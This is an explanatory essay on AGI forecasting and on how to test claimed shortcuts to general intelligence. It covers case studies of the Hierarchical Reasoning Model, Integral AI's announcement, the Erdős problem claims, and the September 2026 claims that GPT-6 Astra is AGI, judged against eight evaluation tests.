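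LeCun's list of missing abilities has held up less consistently. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, can reason and can plan complex actions. A year later, a language model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to maintain that such models can't reason. Models that finish day-long programming tasks can evidently plan on a computer. Memory and physical understanding are more plausible as missing abilities, and only physical understanding has an obvious connection with bodies.

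### How people have forecast AGI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a usable date for human-level AI. The predicted dates often differed by 50 years.

About a third of the forecasts put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. A date in that range is soon enough to make the forecaster's work sound important, but nobody will check it for years. The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

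Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. The pair had apparently misread a column about how each person had reached the forecast, and several people, including Brooks and Moravec, had ended up in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

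Armstrong then compared four groups by occupation. The last column of the table shows the date by which the typical forecaster since 2000 thought human-level AI would more likely than not exist. It comes from AI Impacts (2015), which cleaned up the same data.

| Group | Forecast AI in 10–25 years | Forecast AI in over 75 years | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
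| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

People working directly on AGI were much more optimistic than other AI researchers. We can't tell from this who was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future. The groups are also very small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000.

Armstrong and Sotala explain why even experts might forecast badly. People can predict the progress of steady work fairly well, but not the arrival of a new idea. For example, they thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was probably not close because the problem had been open for so long, but a proof came 14 years later.

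### What base rate follows

All 15 of the forecasts that had come due by 2012 were wrong. A standard way to estimate a chance from a few trials is Laplace's rule of succession:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

With no successes in 15 trials, the chance that the next forecast to come due is right would be 1/17, or about 6%.

That figure is a reason to distrust a confident date, but it is too crude to weigh against detailed evidence about current systems. Any forecast that puts AGI earlier than its actual arrival will fail, so we would see an unbroken run of failures even on the day before it arrived. The 15 forecasts also weren't independent trials, since most date from before the AI winter and concerned much the same kinds of program. Only forecasts of early dates could have failed by 2012, so a 1970 forecast that AGI would take 80 years wouldn't be among the 15.

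The sample also leaves out people who had no exciting forecast to announce. AI Impacts found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. In the early 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists as there were people known to have made public forecasts before 1980. Most of those he surveyed correctly expected that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but people usually quote the optimists.

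Stories about single projects and barriers have the same bias. People remember Markram's hologram because it never appeared, and LeCun's table because a chatbot soon got the answer right. Few people retell a modest forecast that came true or a barrier that remained. Nobody has a complete list of either, so it would be wrong to calculate a success rate for bodily routes or for sceptics from the cases here.

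Judging by these cases, an announced date for a breakthrough is more likely to be too early than too late. But a missed date is weak evidence that the breakthrough can't happen, since chess-playing machines and driverless taxis both arrived after predicted dates had passed. A claim that machines can never do a particular task without a body deserves little confidence if it rests only on how people do the task. Predictions that a machine will take years to become reliable in unfamiliar places have held up much better, whether or not the machine had a body.

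## How can a real shortcut be told from an apparent one?

Announced breakthroughs usually arrive late, which is a reason to doubt a new one, but only evidence about a particular system can settle whether it works. The public mostly sees demonstrations, which are weaker evidence than they look because a false shortcut can often produce a good demonstration too, as the excellent ones of SHRDLU and Watson show.

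### What a demonstration is worth

Bayes' rule gives how much evidence should change our belief in a claim. It compares how often we would see the evidence if the claim were true with how often we would see it if the claim were false. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose we give a claimed shortcut a 5% chance of being real. We then see an impressive demonstration, of a kind we would see 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false:

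chance after the demonstration = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 14%

The claim is still probably false. Next, the system passes an independent test on problems it has never seen. A real shortcut would pass 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time:

chance after the test = (0.136 × 0.80) / (0.136 × 0.80 + 0.864 × 0.05) ≈ 72%

Passing the test raises the chance that the shortcut is real far more than the demonstration did, because false shortcuts hardly ever pass. This holds even though a real shortcut is less likely to pass the test than to succeed in the demonstration. If the system had failed the test, the chance would have dropped to about 3%.

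The second calculation assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true, so a false shortcut that gave a good demonstration is no more likely to pass the test than any other false shortcut. This fails if the same flaw affects both results. For example, if the test problems resemble the ones the makers practised on, perhaps half of the false shortcuts with good demonstrations would pass. The test would then raise the chance that the claim is true only from 14% to about 20%. For the same reason, a tenth video from the same laboratory adds little evidence.

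People who start from different beliefs will still disagree afterwards. Someone who began at 0.5% would reach only about 19% after the same demonstration and test. But they should all want evidence that a false shortcut would rarely produce.

### Eight tests

These tests are ways of getting that evidence:

1. *The makers fixed the target beforehand.* Otherwise they can look at the results and then choose a definition that their system meets. To pass, they must publish the definition, the tasks and the passing score before they run the system. The consultancy Forrester wrote down its criteria for AGI in August 2025 and judged later systems by them, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. That doesn't make the criteria good, but readers can check whether they moved.
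2. *The makers name the requirement they avoided and what replaced it.* "It doesn't need a body" is too vague to check. Aw and colleagues were specific: their vision model never moved anything, and video from cameras on infants' heads took the place of moving. Naming the replacement also lets others ask what it cost.
3. *The result holds on held-out problems*, meaning problems that neither the system nor its makers could have seen beforehand. Without them, memory can look like ability. Passing means that someone else writes the problems and keeps them secret, and that the system scores about as well on them as on the public ones.
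4. *Ablations and an equal-sized baseline show which part did the work.* An ablation removes one component and measures how far performance falls. A baseline is an ordinary system of the same size that gets the same data and training. New systems usually differ from old ones in several ways, and the makers may credit the wrong one.
5. *The gain survives a neutral harness and an equal budget.* A harness is the software around a model that decides what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. New controls alone took GPT-6 Astra from five successes in ten to ten in ten at standing bottles upright. A fair comparison runs both systems in software that neither maker tuned, with the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation.
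6. *The makers report reliability, speed and cost.* A video of one success looks the same whether the system succeeds every time or once in fifty attempts. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot beat the human record for the 100 metres, but Understanding Robots reports that the runners stopped by hitting a barrier and that one caught fire. Passing means publishing every attempt, including the failures, with times and prices.
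7. *Outsiders have reproduced the result.* Makers can overlook their own mistakes, and they have little incentive to look for them. An independent group should get roughly the same result from the published code or from access to the system. This is slow with robots: the start-up Pantograph needed six robots and a day and a half for 160 trials.
8. *Performance on the remaining hard part is rising.* SHRDLU's successors never got far beyond the blocks. To pass, the makers must say which tasks still defeat the system, and later versions must do better on those tasks, not just on the ones that already worked.

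Failing different tests can mean different things. A system that fails on held-out problems may have no real ability. If a system works but its makers credited the wrong component, anyone who builds on their explanation may waste years.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published a small network that seemed to show what AI could gain by copying the brain. The company says its mission is to reach AGI through "a radically new architecture" that draws partly on neuroscience. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed two connected modules that work at different speeds, as regions of the brain do. The fast module handles details, and the slow one is meant for abstract planning. The fast module updates several times while the slow one stays fixed, then the slow module updates once and the fast one starts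 again. The network can repeat this whole process up to 16 times to improve its answer.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had 27 million parameters and no general training on text. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A far larger OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, had scored 34.5%. If HRM's brain-like design was responsible for its score, the design was a way around both a lifetime of experience and the enormous amount of text used to train language models.

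Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse brain. They measured the number of independent directions in which each module's activity varied. After training, this number was about three times as high in the slow module as in the fast one. In mice, the corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the cortex is about 2.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational. Such a resemblance could appear whether or not it helped the network solve puzzles.

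ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then tested the claim and published the results that August in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden tasks, in a run that took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50. ARC Prize considered the drop from the public tasks larger than usual, but it would have expected a score of around 10% or less if HRM had merely fitted the public puzzles. The main result was therefore real, though limited, and HRM scored only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

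The explanation held up much less well. ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with a same-sized transformer, the standard kind of network behind language models. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about five percentage points of HRM, which used more computation. The original paper had also compared HRM with a transformer, but its comparison added both the two modules and the mechanism that decides how many rounds to run, so it couldn't separate their effects.

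Most of the gain came from elsewhere. Letting the network revise its answer once raised its score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. The revisions mattered mainly during training. A network trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one round to answer. Rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of the puzzles were also important, although 300 copies of each worked nearly as well as the 1,000 that Wang and colleagues used.

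ARC Prize also found that HRM trains on a new puzzle's examples beforehand, together with a label for each puzzle. At test time it receives only the label and the grid to transform. The answers stay hidden, so this isn't cheating, but HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on. When ARC Prize trained it only on examples from the 400 puzzles it would be tested on, without the other 560, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% before. Most of its skill therefore came from training on those particular puzzles.

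Other researchers reached similar conclusions about the hierarchy. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and enlarged the fast one to compensate. The modified model did as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that networks that revise their answers beat those that answer in one pass, but a network that did this without a hierarchy solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM.

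The most damaging comparison for the biological explanation is with a smaller network that did better. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) complained that the HRM paper had no ablation table, which made it hard to tell which parts helped. Her Tiny Recursive Model kept the repeated revision but used a single network with 7 million parameters and did not rely on an argument from biology. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. However, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting among 1,000 answers added almost 11 points, and that the model scored zero without the correct puzzle label.

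HRM's Sudoku results are a reason to set an exact target. Its nearly perfect results came from training on about 3.8 million puzzles, but the paper's abstract mentions them right after a sentence about 1,000 training examples. With 1,000 training puzzles, HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles and Jolicoeur-Martineau's model solved 87%, according to her figures.

Sapient's next paper, *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), was much better on this point. It adapted the design to language and added one change at a time, keeping training computation equal. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, an ordinary transformer scored 41%. Training it only to produce answers to questions raised this to 48%, and letting it read each question in both directions raised it to 53%. Then switching to the hierarchical design raised it to 61%. A larger transformer with about the same training computation scored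 57%.

By this account, the architecture contributed to the gain, but changes to training contributed more. The hierarchy could be more useful for language than for grid puzzles. The evidence comes from the company that makes the model, so outside researchers still need to replicate the results, and the paper specifies exactly what they need to check.

### Integral AI's "AGI-capable" model

On 8 December 2025 Integral AI, a Tokyo company founded by two former Google employees, announced what it called the world's first "AGI-capable" model. It said the model's architecture mirrors the layers of the human neocortex. The company works on embodied AGI, so it was not trying to avoid the body. A claim to have found the right way to use a body needs the same tests as a claim to do without one, because having a body was not enough for Cog.

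The company defined AGI by three conditions:

- The system teaches itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar domains, without existing datasets or human help.
- It learns safely and reliably, without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects.
- The total energy it uses to learn a skill is no more than a person would use to learn the same skill.

The company deserves credit for giving any conditions, and these are demanding in some ways, but they leave out most of what other definitions require. They don't specify how many skills the system must learn or how well it must perform them, so a machine could meet them with a few simple skills and still fall far short of a typical adult. The word "capable" weakens the claim further. The chief executive, Jad Tarifi, called the model "still in its infancy", and it is unclear what observation would show that a model at such an early stage was *not*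 capable of AGI.

The announcement's evidence was an interactive sandbox and a statement that robots had learned new skills in real surroundings without supervision. It did not name the skills or give success rates, the number of attempts, a comparison with another system or energy measurements.

The missing energy figure is surprising because energy is the easiest of the three conditions to check. A person's body uses roughly 100 watts at rest, so 100 hours of practice uses about 10 kilowatt-hours. A single AI chip drawing 700 watts would use that much in about 14 hours. The company could have published the measured energy use for one skill and said whether that figure included the model's earlier training.

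In *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, Danaylov (2025) called the claim credible after an interview with Tarifi. A community news post, *Tokyo Startup Claims It Built A Brain Inspired AGI That Teaches Itself*, noted extreme scepticism among outside experts and no public proof. The sceptics had the better case, though they could show only that evidence was missing, not that the model failed. The announcement is weaker evidence than the demonstration in the illustrative example, which moved the estimate from 5% to 14%, because a company with a false shortcut could easily have made it too.

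### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left well over a thousand problems scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 this list led OpenAI staff to announce a breakthrough that hadn't happened.

The first post was accurate. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wrote on 12 October that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Erdős Problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice president, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

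According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom replied that the claim was a "dramatic misrepresentation" and that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and that Demis Hassabis called the episode embarrassing.

GPT-5's search was still useful. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney describe it in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). The solution to Problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The paper that settled Problem 515 proved something more general and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question, so recognising it as a solution took some mathematical understanding as well as a search engine. But finding an existing proof is a different ability from discovering a new one,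 and only discovering a new one would show that a system can go beyond inherited experience.

The problems were not held out, because their answers were in print. This mistake is easy to repeat. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that on Christmas morning 2025 a Cambridge student, Kevin Barreto, posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. Problem 397, for which GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof, was a question from a 2012 Chinese team-selection contest, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Checking a proof by computer can show that it is correct, but not whether it is new.

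Even careful counts can mislead. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to work through 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 13 successes, five that seemed to be new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. It warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both proofs and search results and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Quanta Magazine counts four of the 13 solutions as new and nine as old.

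Mathematicians have since made such claims easier to check. Some now post failed literature searches on Bloom's site as informal evidence that a problem is unsolved. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) states open problems in formal language in advance, which fixes what a proof must show. It also includes easy versions of some problems, because an unexpected disproof of one can reveal a mistake in the wording. The collection *OpenFrontiers* (2026) removed a problem after its answer was found in the literature.

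Later claims were much better supported. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. The success rate was only 2.5%, but the team disclosed both the failures and the cost. The same month, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. Nine prominent mathematicians assessed the proof in a companion paper. Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so an earlier disproof was unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

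Outsiders couldn't run OpenAI's internal model, but they could check the proof without doing so. They had to rely on the company's account of how much help the model had received. A new proof is good evidence that a system can do original mathematics, but a claim about how it produced the proof needs separate evidence.

### Testing claims that a body is necessary

People who say a machine can't do something without a body should face the same tests. Above all, they should name an observation that would prove them wrong. Yann LeCun's prediction about the book on the table was wrong, but it was useful because everyone could see what would refute it. Bender and Koller's claim that a sufficiently sensitive test will expose a system trained only on text is less useful, because a defender can always say that any test a system passes wasn't sensitive enough.

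Sceptics also have to say in advance what observation would change their minds, so that they can't dismiss a success afterwards as "simulated" intelligence. There may be no observation that would count against the view that a body is part of what intelligence *is*. That doesn't make the view false, since it may be a proposal about how to use the word, but in that case it gives no reason to expect a machine without a body to fail at any particular task.

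Once thousands of people have discussed LeCun's table online, a correct answer about it proves little, because the system may have learned the answer from those discussions. A test that is fair to both sceptics and enthusiasts would use new situations that depend on the same physical knowledge, and the sceptic and the system's makers would agree on the scoring before anyone saw the system's answers.

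A sceptic also has to show that the missing body caused the failure. Robots that learned from robot data also have trouble with grasping, for example. By Bayes' rule, a failure that is about equally likely whether or not bodies are necessary should hardly change our minds. The equivalent of an ablation would be to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without a body. Both models would need a suitable interface for acting in the test, since a poor one can make a capable model fail.

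Keeping track of one's own position would be a good ability to test this way, because language models were poor at it in Anthropic's robot study and moving around could plausibly teach it. A defender of embodiment could predict that models without a body will stay poor at it in unfamiliar buildings, even as their other abilities improve, while matched models with a body get better. If the bodiless models caught up, the defender would have been wrong about that ability. If they stayed behind through several generations, with fair controls and plenty of recorded video to learn from, the case for a body would be much stronger.

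## Did the 2026 claims that AGI had arrived pass these tests?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, two well-known executives suggested that AGI had arrived. Integral AI's earlier announcement had given outsiders almost nothing to check, but they measured Astra in detail, so the eight tests can show which parts of the claim had support.

### What Huang and Brockman said

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has meant different things by AGI. HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit* reports that in 2023 he described it as software that could do reasonably well on tests of normal human intelligence, and expected it within five years. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it already existed. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular billion-dollar app. He put the odds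 of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

On 6 September Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI, but he did not define AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, and that Huang promised 400,000 more chips in the same post. Because of this financial interest, his word adds little to the evidence, though the claim could still be true.

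Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful. At the launch briefing on 3 September, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He finished with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He had also said that most people's threshold for AGI would be met by the previous model, Astra or the next one (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

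Accounts differ on whether Brockman had a definition of AGI in mind. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) finds that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web interprets Brockman as using the definition in OpenAI's charter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives that definition as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

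If he did mean the charter, the published results don't establish his claim. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business tasks. That was more than double the 18.1% of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most work, unless people also do badly on the test.

### Learning a game without instructions

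The best evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026. It consists of two-dimensional puzzle games that the player has never seen. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what each action does by trying it, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so a model gets less credit for finishing a level after a lot of aimless wandering than for finishing in few actions.

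This is more relevant to the debate about bodies than an exam would be, because the player's actions determine what it observes next, which Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential to understanding. However, the player's body, if it has one, is only a piece in a game.

In the spring, leading models could barely play; OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning between steps. In the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games.

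Astra's notes show some of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which actions to take, in order. In one game it noted that on turn 5 the player was at coordinates (24, 20), carrying nothing and facing west. Language models had been poor at tracking their own position in Anthropic's robot study. The games make this much easier because every object has exact coordinates and the model receives each picture as text.

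ARC Prize also tested Astra when it could write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. The people whose scores set the baseline had no such tools, so this run shows what the model and its tools can do together.

Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, was delighted. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls Astra impressive but says that the key question is how robust this ability is, and that success at the games doesn't prove AGI. ARC Prize had also said, when it launched the test, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. After testing Astra, it repeated that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

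### Which score counts?

The dispute about the two harnesses began before Astra existed. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness made its models look worse than they were, for two reasons:

- After every action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time.
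- Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part, so the model also forgot what it had done.

OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning and summarise a long history instead of deleting it. When OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

The argument is sound within limits, since nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by wiping their memory of every plan. But ARC Prize also has a reason for its standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the choice of what to write down to the model. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to work under those conditions.

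ARC Prize's results for Astra show how much depends on the choice. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The simplest version of OpenAI's explanation does not easily account for the bottom row. With effort set to "none", the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rises by more than 60 points. Most of that gain may have come from the better record of earlier moves.

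The stronger objection concerns how OpenAI presented the result. Its launch table compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and disclosed only in a footnote that Astra had run in a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and admits that the site's launch coverage repeated OpenAI's comparison. The other fair comparison would run both models in OpenAI's harness. A commenter in the forum thread *GPT-6 Astra*, started by kibae, quoted OpenAI's estimate that Sol would score around 30% there.

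Astra is far ahead of Sol either way. But The Next Web also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level. Huang has not congratulated Anthropic, although Opus 5 would also qualify as AGI if clearing the games in a favourable harness were enough.

Even Astra's lower score, the standard result of 62.7%, may be better than it looks. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, since many people use more actions than the baseline or don't finish. Astra's score comes from a different set of games, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the estimate makes it hard to dismiss Astra's result as far below human level.

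### Why another index hardly moved

On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra appeared to be no improvement. It scored 61.2, against 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Astra's average score barely changed because its gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Its hallucination rate on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, and it improved at long office tasks. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it did worse than Sol on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and also in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

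Artificial Analysis then replaced the index with a new version that had harder tasks and more private questions. Scores from the two versions can't be compared, so a later rise or fall in Astra's ranking might reflect the new questions more than any change in the model. The flat score is fair evidence against a large gain in ability across all kinds of work, but it is little evidence of how well the model learns unfamiliar games, which is a different skill.

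### Older tests and a bet

Because there is no agreed test for AGI, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Some of these, such as Turing's, need only conversation, while the coffee test and the Robot Student Test are among those that need a body. The society notes that several proposed parts of general intelligence had not been tested directly on Astra. Astra directed a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the robot did not make coffee, so Astra has not yet passed the coffee test.

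The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. An internal OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only helped formalise and check it. "OpenAI has AGI" and "Astra is AGI" are therefore different claims, and evidence for one may not support the other.

The comparison includes a list of ten tasks from a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agree that an AI able to do eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality:

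1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
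8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn proofs written for people into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage and Marcus left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in hardware. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if AI hasn't met the bet's terms by the end of 2027, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if it has.

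In September Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The video games and the proofs look like the best candidates. Passing eight would be very convincing evidence of AGI, but a system could fail and still match a typical adult. The bettors themselves describe only four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, so nearly everyone would fail. Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

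Shane Legg's standard for minimal AGI is closer to what a typical adult can do. CNA reports that in September he called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, and kept his estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Legg works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his proposed test would take months, and Huang made his announcement three days after the launch.

### The eight tests

1. *Did the makers fix the target beforehand?* No. Huang changed his definition and then dropped it, and Brockman left the decision to users. ARC Prize did fix its target, but it had ruled out in advance the conclusion that the executives drew.
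2. *Did they name the requirement they avoided and what replaced it?* No. Neither man said which part of human development Astra had done without. In the games, acting on a grid replaces acting in the physical world, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much Astra owes to text, images, practice in games or robot data.
3. *Did the result hold on held-out problems?* Yes, for the games. Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's semi-private set, not the 25 public demonstration games. OpenAI may still have trained it on similar puzzles, and nobody has run a hidden test that covers the whole range of cognitive tasks.
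4. *Do ablations show which part did the work?* Only in part. Running one model in two harnesses isolates the effect of the harness very well. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the model, because Brockman declined to discuss its size or architecture.
5. *Did the gain survive a neutral harness and an equal budget?* The gain over earlier models survived the neutral harness, and it was still very large, though the runs didn't have equal budgets. The claim to match people's efficiency has not passed, since that figure comes from the harness that preserves reasoning.
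6. *Did the makers report reliability, speed and cost?* The record is mixed. ARC Prize published a score and a price for every setting, including $18,817 for the 99.9% run, while people earned about $13 for each game they attempted. OpenAI's own figures were less steady. According to The Next Web, *Fortune* found that five of them changed after publication, and that Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. One suspicious change looks innocent, however. A draft gave the game score as 98.6% instead of 99.9%, and both numbers are real results, from different effort settings.
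7. *Have outsiders reproduced the result?* ARC Prize ran the games itself, so that result doesn't rest on OpenAI's word. Nobody could reproduce the claim of AGI, because it came with no procedure to repeat.
8. *Is performance on the remaining hard part rising?* Mostly. Astra scored 64.6% on a test of scientific computer work where Sol had scored 22.4%, and a later version controlled a simulated humanoid much better. But it went backwards in customer support, and its makers didn't say which weaknesses stood between it and AGI.

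### A large advance, AGI, and doing without a body

Judged by these tests, the claim that Astra was a *large advance* is well supported. An independent organisation evaluated Astra on unpublished games, using a harness that OpenAI considered unfair to its models. Astra still scored about twice as high as the next-best model in the launch table.

These results don't support the claim that Astra was AGI, though it might have met some reasonable definition without anyone having shown it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of general intelligence, and that there may never be a single test for all of it. To conclude from a near-perfect score in the games that Astra was AGI, someone would have to show that the same ability carries over to work that involves vague goals, changing rules and other people.

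Whether AGI needs a body is a separate question, and neither executive claimed that it doesn't. The coffee test would have ruled Astra out for anyone who thinks physical skill belongs in the definition. For everyone else, the games showed that a system with no physical body can explore an unfamiliar environment, discover its rules by acting, and do so in fewer moves than most people. This narrower result is still important because it counts against the view that such learning requires muscles. It leaves open how well such a system would do where actions have uncertain results and the system must work from what a camera shows.

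Astra's shortcomings aren't evidence that AGI needs a body either. It did worse in customer support, scientific programming and reading long documents, all of which people do at a desk.
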